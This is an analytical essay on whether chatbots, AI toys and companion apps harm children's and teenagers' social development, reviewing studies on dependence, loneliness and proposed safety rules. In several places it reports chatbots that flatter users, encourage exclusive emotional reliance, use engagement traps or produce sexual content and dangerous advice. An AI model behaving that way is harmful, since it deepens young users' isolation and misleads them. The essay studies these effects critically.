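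A toy doesn't need a mind to help a child practice understanding feelings. A child who decides that a doll is sad because her sister went to school without her is reasoning about feelings and what causes them. A better argument against talking toys than their lack of a mind is that they take over the part the child would have imagined, but don't offer a real person's point of view.

Very little research has tested this. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports on a University of Cambridge project about children up to age five. The researchers found only seven earlier studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, before toys with today's language models became common. They then observed 14 children and their parents with an AI toy called Gabbo. The toy could not always tell the parent from the child, which made it hard for parents and children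 to play with it together. When one child told the toy it was time to go to sleep, it replied that it did not sleep. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to follow the guidelines.

In that exchange, Gabbo was worse for pretend play than a doll that can't talk, which a child could have pretended was asleep. This supports the better version of Cerioli's argument. It also shows a difficulty with her wish for chatbots that never pretend to be human, because Gabbo's honest reply about sleep spoiled the game. The iRAISE Lab did not settle whether a fictional character may claim physical sensations, and pretend play is a good reason to allow some exceptions.

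The study included only 14 children and did not measure what they learned, so it cannot show that such toys slow the development of theory of mind. Cerioli advises "extreme caution" but thinks AI toys could eventually be useful. For example, a toy that required turn-taking would address one of her complaints.

### Whom children ask about other people

Children can also use a chatbot to make sense of people, as they might use a parent. Astor, Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University published an experiment on this in September 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), the researchers gave 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds a list of 21 questions. For each question, the child chose to get an answer from either their parent, who was on the phone in a nearby room, or ChatGPT, which answered aloud from a tablet.

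Seven questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word. The other seven were about understanding people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing. The researchers scored each set from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always ChatGPT). Converted into numbers of questions, the averages are:

| Questions put to ChatGPT, out of seven | Age 6 | Age 8 |
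|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Understanding other people | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Children chose ChatGPT for questions about people at least as often as for questions about facts. This is a problem if they think both kinds of question have one correct answer. The reason a classmate keeps staring, for example, depends on who the classmate is and what happened at break, which a parent may know or think to ask about. But the researchers had told ChatGPT not to ask follow-up questions. Cerioli says of advice in general that a parent's imperfect answer can be better than a chatbot's because it starts a conversation with someone who knows the child's life.

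Of all 70 children, 82% said that the AI could make mistakes. An earlier experiment, *Children prefer to learn from smart devices* (Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues, 2021), found that 30 children aged five and six would rather learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo than from a person, even though they did not trust it more.

Novelty may explain part of the Uppsala result. The children had just spent about five minutes chatting with ChatGPT, which had been given their names and interests, and had watched a demonstration of what it could do. They all lived in one Swedish university city, and the researchers did not ask them why they chose as they did. The researchers supplied the questions, so the experiment cannot show how often a child would take a worry about a classmate to a chatbot at home. It also did not test whether the answers made children better or worse at understanding people.

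### When a chatbot may help

Some friction is harmful. By the equation above, a teenager whose classmates mock them whenever they speak will learn to expect mockery. They may then stop speaking and never find out that other people would have been kinder. A chatbot that questions their belief that everyone hates them could help, as long as it doesn't become a reason to avoid people. Researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland similarly note that AI can comfort lonely or bullied children but may also reinforce their isolation. Cerioli accepts that friction can be excessive, and wants teenagers to struggle but not to the point where it is "really bad".

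Neugnot-Cerioli also accepts that chatbots can help teenagers practise difficult conversations, especially those who are socially anxious or have no adult they trust. Internet Matters found that 23% of children who had used a chatbot had asked it for advice, a category that includes practising conversations with friends. Ha and her coauthors add that teenagers who are disabled, LGBTQ or living in rural areas may have few other places to get advice.

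Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies early development, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a social robot, but that they still have to learn to read in front of people. Similarly, an anxious teenager who repeatedly practises an apology with a chatbot benefits only if they then apologise to their friend.

Developers can also build chatbots that disagree. Cerioli would like chatbots to offer several possible explanations for a friend's behaviour, so that the teenager has to judge which one fits. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received criticism were more willing to repair a conflict, which suggests that disagreement from a chatbot can be useful. But if such a chatbot is only an option, many people may not choose it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 adults try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version without labels, and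 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they didn't think its advice was more useful. A teenager can also ignore a challenging chatbot's objections without risking a friendship, which isn't true of a friend's objections.

Cerioli compares AI to a friend whom a runner calls on a day when they have no motivation to train for a five-kilometre race. If the friend comes along, the run is easier but the runner still gets fitter. If the friend runs the five kilometres instead, the runner gains nothing. She tells teenagers to distinguish good use of AI from bad by asking whether they are running with it or it is running for them.

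The best evidence for this distinction comes from a mathematics experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024). During practice, students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI. Students with a tutoring version, which gave hints developed with teachers' help rather than complete answers, scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practiced without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same.

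The experiment in Turkey supports Cerioli's view that design matters, but it also suggests that practice with a chatbot may not carry over to situations without one. The tutoring version prevented the harm but didn't make students better at maths on their own, even though they had done very well in practice. A teenager could likewise sound confident with a chatbot and be no better at talking to a friend. To test this, researchers would have to observe teenagers in real conversations without a chatbot's help, and Cerioli cites no study that has done so.

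## Dependence on chatbots and the limits Cerioli proposes

Cerioli's fourth premise is that heavy use of a chatbot as a friend or adviser takes the place of practice relating to people. By heavy use she means emotional reliance more than long hours. A child relies emotionally on a chatbot when they depend on it for comfort, reassurance or decisions so much that it crowds out other sources. Cerioli therefore worries more about a child confiding in a chatbot for fifteen minutes a day than about one being quizzed on schoolwork for two hours.

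A survey of older adults in Guangzhou gives some reason to distinguish dependence on chatbots from frequent use. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that people who used AI for company were less lonely, but that the more emotionally dependent of these users were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how often they used it. A single survey of older people cannot show what causes loneliness in teenagers, but it suggests that counting hours is a poor way to find the children at risk.

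### How reliance develops

Cerioli told Pixel Parenting that teenagers usually start using chatbots for homework. The answers are good, so they try a more personal question, perhaps about a quarrel, and that answer feels good too. The chatbot is available at any hour. Teenagers also say it doesn't judge them, and they can tell it about a problem without worrying their parents. Some end up asking it what to wear in the morning or running every text to a friend through ChatGPT before sending it.

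Cerioli thinks relying on a chatbot gives insecure teenagers a false sense of safety, because it seems to have the right answer to everything. She compares them to a child who never takes the training wheels off a bicycle and so never learns whether they could ride without them. A teenager who has ChatGPT check every text doesn't find out whether their own words would have worked. This harm differs from a loss of social skills, because the teenager still sees how the friend reacts.

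There is some evidence that adults drift towards personal use of chatbots. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had made the chatbot a bigger part of daily life at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. The other 108 had stopped altogether, so reliance is not inevitable. Character.AI is built around talking to characters, so the study does not show the shift from homework to personal use that Cerioli describes.

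Cerioli's story of the girl who grieved for her companion after spending 20 hours with it over a weekend is an anecdote, and the girl stopped using it without anyone's help. The girl told Cerioli about it after hearing her say in a talk that feeling drawn to a chatbot is normal. Cerioli concludes that shaming such users is risky, because it adds to their distress and keeps them silent. Members of a youth group also told her that they would never admit to their peers that they used AI for emotional support. Cerioli advises parents who discover that their child has a companion to wait a day if they feel panicked, and then to ask what the child gets from it.

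### Teenagers who say they use a chatbot too much

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) examines teenagers' public accounts of such problems. The researchers, most of them at Drexel University, searched Reddit's Character.AI forum for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", and kept 318 posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. They presented the work at a conference in April 2026.

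| What the posts described | Share of the 318 posts |
|---|---|
| Frustration with their own use | 18.9% |
| Attachment to a bot | 13.5% |
| Putting the app before everything else | 12.6% |
| Using the app to cope with stress or distress | 12.3% |
| Using the app because of loneliness or isolation | 7.6% |
| Losing relationships or becoming more isolated | 7.6% |
| Quitting and then returning | 4.7% |

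Namvarpour and colleagues found examples of all six features in a common model of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, escalating use, distress when stopping, conflict and relapse. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Another stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to the app.

That last post is a clear case of displacement in an adolescent. But the researchers searched for posts about overuse, so their percentages cannot show how common displacement is among teenagers, or even among Character.AI users. The posts also suggest that isolation can be a cause of use as well as a result, since as many give loneliness as a reason for using the app as mention lost relationships or growing isolation.

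### Whether chatbots take the place of people

A chatbot takes away a teenager's practice with people only when it replaces a conversation the teenager would otherwise have had, not when it replaces an hour of watching videos. Thao Ha and her coauthors call the harmful replacement of conversations "relational displacement". According to Arizona State University, teenagers who advised them gave the everyday example of asking AI for homework help instead of contacting a classmate.

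Cerioli cites *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. In it, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

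The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. Neugnot-Cerioli correctly reports this as an association. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so those who talked longest may have done so because they were already lonely. Because everyone used a chatbot, the experiment cannot show what would have happened without one.

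In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Using Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw it as more human-like reported a greater impact on their relationships, but that measure included both helpful and harmful effects.

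That experiment required at least three and a half hours of use in total over three weeks. The girl in Cerioli's anecdote spent almost six times that long with her companion in one weekend. The experiment is therefore good evidence that light use does little harm to most adults in the short term, but very weak evidence about the heavy users who concern Cerioli.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of displacement over a longer period. At the second survey, people who used Character.AI more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were weak. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use was 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with others. Multiplying this by the link between time with others and well-being (about 0.14) gives a difference in well-being of only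 about 0.02 standard deviations.

The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they also cannot tell whether people saw less of others after turning to the chatbot or turned to it because they already saw few people. Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. Sixty-three percent of participants dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform, which a statistical correction can only partly make up for.

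The amount of time teenagers spend with people is an imperfect test of Cerioli's premise. Confiding in a chatbot for fifteen minutes takes almost no time away from friends, but it may replace the only conversation that week in which a teenager would have told a friend something important. Researchers could test the premise better by asking teenagers whom they told about their last serious problem and tracking whether their answers change as they use chatbots more.

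### Whether loneliness comes first

If lonely people turn to chatbots, heavy users will be lonelier even if chatbots do no harm. A 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use. The results differed by measure. More social use of chatbots predicted more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The researchers call these analyses exploratory. Both effects could be real, with loneliness leading people to chatbots that then make them somewhat lonelier.

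In *AI Technology panic*, the largest study to follow adolescents over time, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Wanting to escape from problems and wanting social contact both helped explain the link. The researchers surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, aged 13 on average, in the spring and autumn of 2022. The share who met their definition of AI dependence rose from 17% to 24%.

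Huang and colleagues conclude that "excessive panic" about AI dependence is unnecessary. That goes too far for today's chatbots, because they counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI and collected their data before ChatGPT was in wide use. Their surveys were also only about half a year apart, and they measured mental health rather than social skills. Still, their result seriously undermines the assumption that a distressed teenager's chatbot use caused the distress.

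There is little newer evidence on adolescents. Danish high-school students who used chatbots for social support were lonelier and felt less supported than others, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, but the Danish study cannot show whether the chatbot use or the loneliness and lack of support came first. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, calls longitudinal evidence on this age group "especially limited". Ha's team was still recruiting in June 2026 for a study that will follow 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for 18 months, using data from their phones.

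Until such studies are published, much of the case depends on findings from adults, and it is hard to say whether these overstate or understate the risk to adolescents. Adolescents may be more vulnerable because they are still learning the skills in question, but school gives them daily contact with other people that an isolated adult may lack. Neugnot-Cerioli accepts that the adult findings "do not automatically generalize to adolescents".

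One of her citations on dependence is also wrong. She cites Brewster and colleagues (2025) for the claim that repeated use can shift people from relying on a tool towards dependence, especially when they are lonely or distressed. Their study, *Characteristics and safety of consumer chatbots for emergent adolescent health concerns*, tested how chatbots answered health-crisis prompts and did not follow users, so it cannot support a claim about repeated use. This was probably a slip, because she describes the study correctly a few sentences earlier and soon afterwards cites two papers that are about dependence.

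### Support for mental health

Some teenagers turn to chatbots because they are already struggling, so a fair assessment has to consider whether chatbots help them. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Li and colleagues, which found that AI chatbots for mental health could reduce depression and distress in some settings. The results varied widely, the studies were short, and few assessed safety thoroughly. The review is now mainly of historical interest because it predates current models and many of the companion apps that teenagers use.

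She also cites McBain and colleagues (2025), who surveyed American adolescents and young adults. A minority had used generative AI for mental-health advice, and users tended to find it useful. This doesn't show that the advice improved their mental health, but it helps explain why teenagers come back.

More recent research on adults has had mixed results. A large study in Japan linked companion use to higher well-being, most strongly among lonely people, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. But in the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots did not measurably improve emotional health.

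A chatbot can also fail when a teenager most needs help. Brewster and colleagues found that chatbots applied safeguards inconsistently when responding to adolescent health crises, and were particularly concerned about companion-style products. Neugnot-Cerioli concludes that chatbots show promise for mental health when they have a narrow purpose and connect users to human support. That is reasonable, but it means the best evidence of benefit comes from products unlike those teenagers mostly confide in.

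### Seven rules for users under 18

The iRAISE Lab workshop produced seven rules for chatbots that talk to anyone under 18:

1. No sexual or romantic framing, including in role-play.
2. No encouragement of emotional over-reliance or exclusivity, as in "only I understand you".
3. No ambiguity about being non-human, including hints of sentience.
4. No habitual agreement that takes the place of honest feedback.
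5. Cautious replies when a message gives little context.
6. A structured response to self-harm and other high-risk topics, with a clear route to human help.
7. No engagement traps, such as language that discourages the user from leaving.

The participants treated these rules as non-negotiable because they thought the possible harm was high and the benefits were weak or available in other ways. The rules rest on expert agreement. Neugnot-Cerioli cites no trial in which a chatbot following the rules made teenagers less dependent or helped them get on better with other people.

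The lack of trials matters more for some rules than for others. Nobody needs a trial to justify stopping a chatbot from having sexual conversations with a 14-year-old. The third rule is less certain to reduce reliance, since people can bond with something they know is a machine. The fourth has some support from experiments on adults, though the effects were smaller or absent when researchers compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one.

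Even a chatbot that followed all seven rules could be available at two in the morning and never judge anyone, which are two of the main reasons Cerioli gives for chatbots' appeal. The report does not settle whether to limit the length of conversations, but suggests that limits may be less necessary if chatbots have less emotional pull. That is plausible for a teenager attached to a character, but less so for one who wants reassurance before sending every text.

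The participants also did not agree on how much empathic language to allow, since warmth might encourage a teenager to seek help or might deepen dependence. They were unsure whether a chatbot should be allowed to use phrases such as "I want to help", which imply intention, and how protections should change with age.

Most importantly, they did not settle whether the rules should cover only products made for teenagers or also general-purpose chatbots that teenagers use privately. Cerioli's own argument requires the broader scope, because in her view how a product is used matters more than how it is labeled.

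### Whether to set an age limit

Common Sense Media, a partner in the coalition that Cerioli helped launch, takes a stricter position on companions. It does not recommend them for anyone under 18, according to CBS News. Its chief executive, James Steyer, said its 2025 survey made him very concerned about children's exposure to these products. In its own tests that year, companion apps had readily produced sexual content and dangerous advice. The argument for caution is that these apps are made to form a relationship with the user, and children should not have to use them before companies have worked out how to make them safe.

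Neugnot-Cerioli writes that adolescents should be able to use generative AI and benefit from it, but that most current systems are adult products that teenagers happen to use. She wants companies to redesign them, mainly because AI can help teenagers find information, rehearse conversations and put a worry into words, especially if they have few people to turn to. A ban could also add to the shame that she thinks keeps young users from asking for help.

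The two positions are closer than they seem, because Common Sense Media's advice is about companions, while Cerioli is defending access to AI in general. Under her rules, an app could not play a girlfriend, hint at feelings or encourage a special bond, which would remove much of what companion apps sell. She already tells parents to avoid any product marketed as a child's "new best friend".

They differ more over what to regulate. An age limit on companion apps is simple to state and doesn't require anyone to judge how warm a reply may be. But it would not cover a teenager who confides in a general-purpose chatbot, and the teenagers who spoke to Ha's team called age verification ineffective. Cerioli's approach covers that teenager if companies apply the rules to every chatbot and someone checks that they do.

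Character.AI introduced something close to an age limit in November 2025, when it began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s. The Reddit posts are older than that change, but they suggest how some users might react. In 22 of them, teenagers were upset by earlier updates that had removed features or characters, and in six they had tried similar sites. Other teenagers said restrictions had helped them leave. In Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, Afsaneh Razi, who led the research, calls for ways to stop using chatbots that don't feel abrupt or final. Even a justified age limit would work better if companies gave existing users some warning and help finding support elsewhere.
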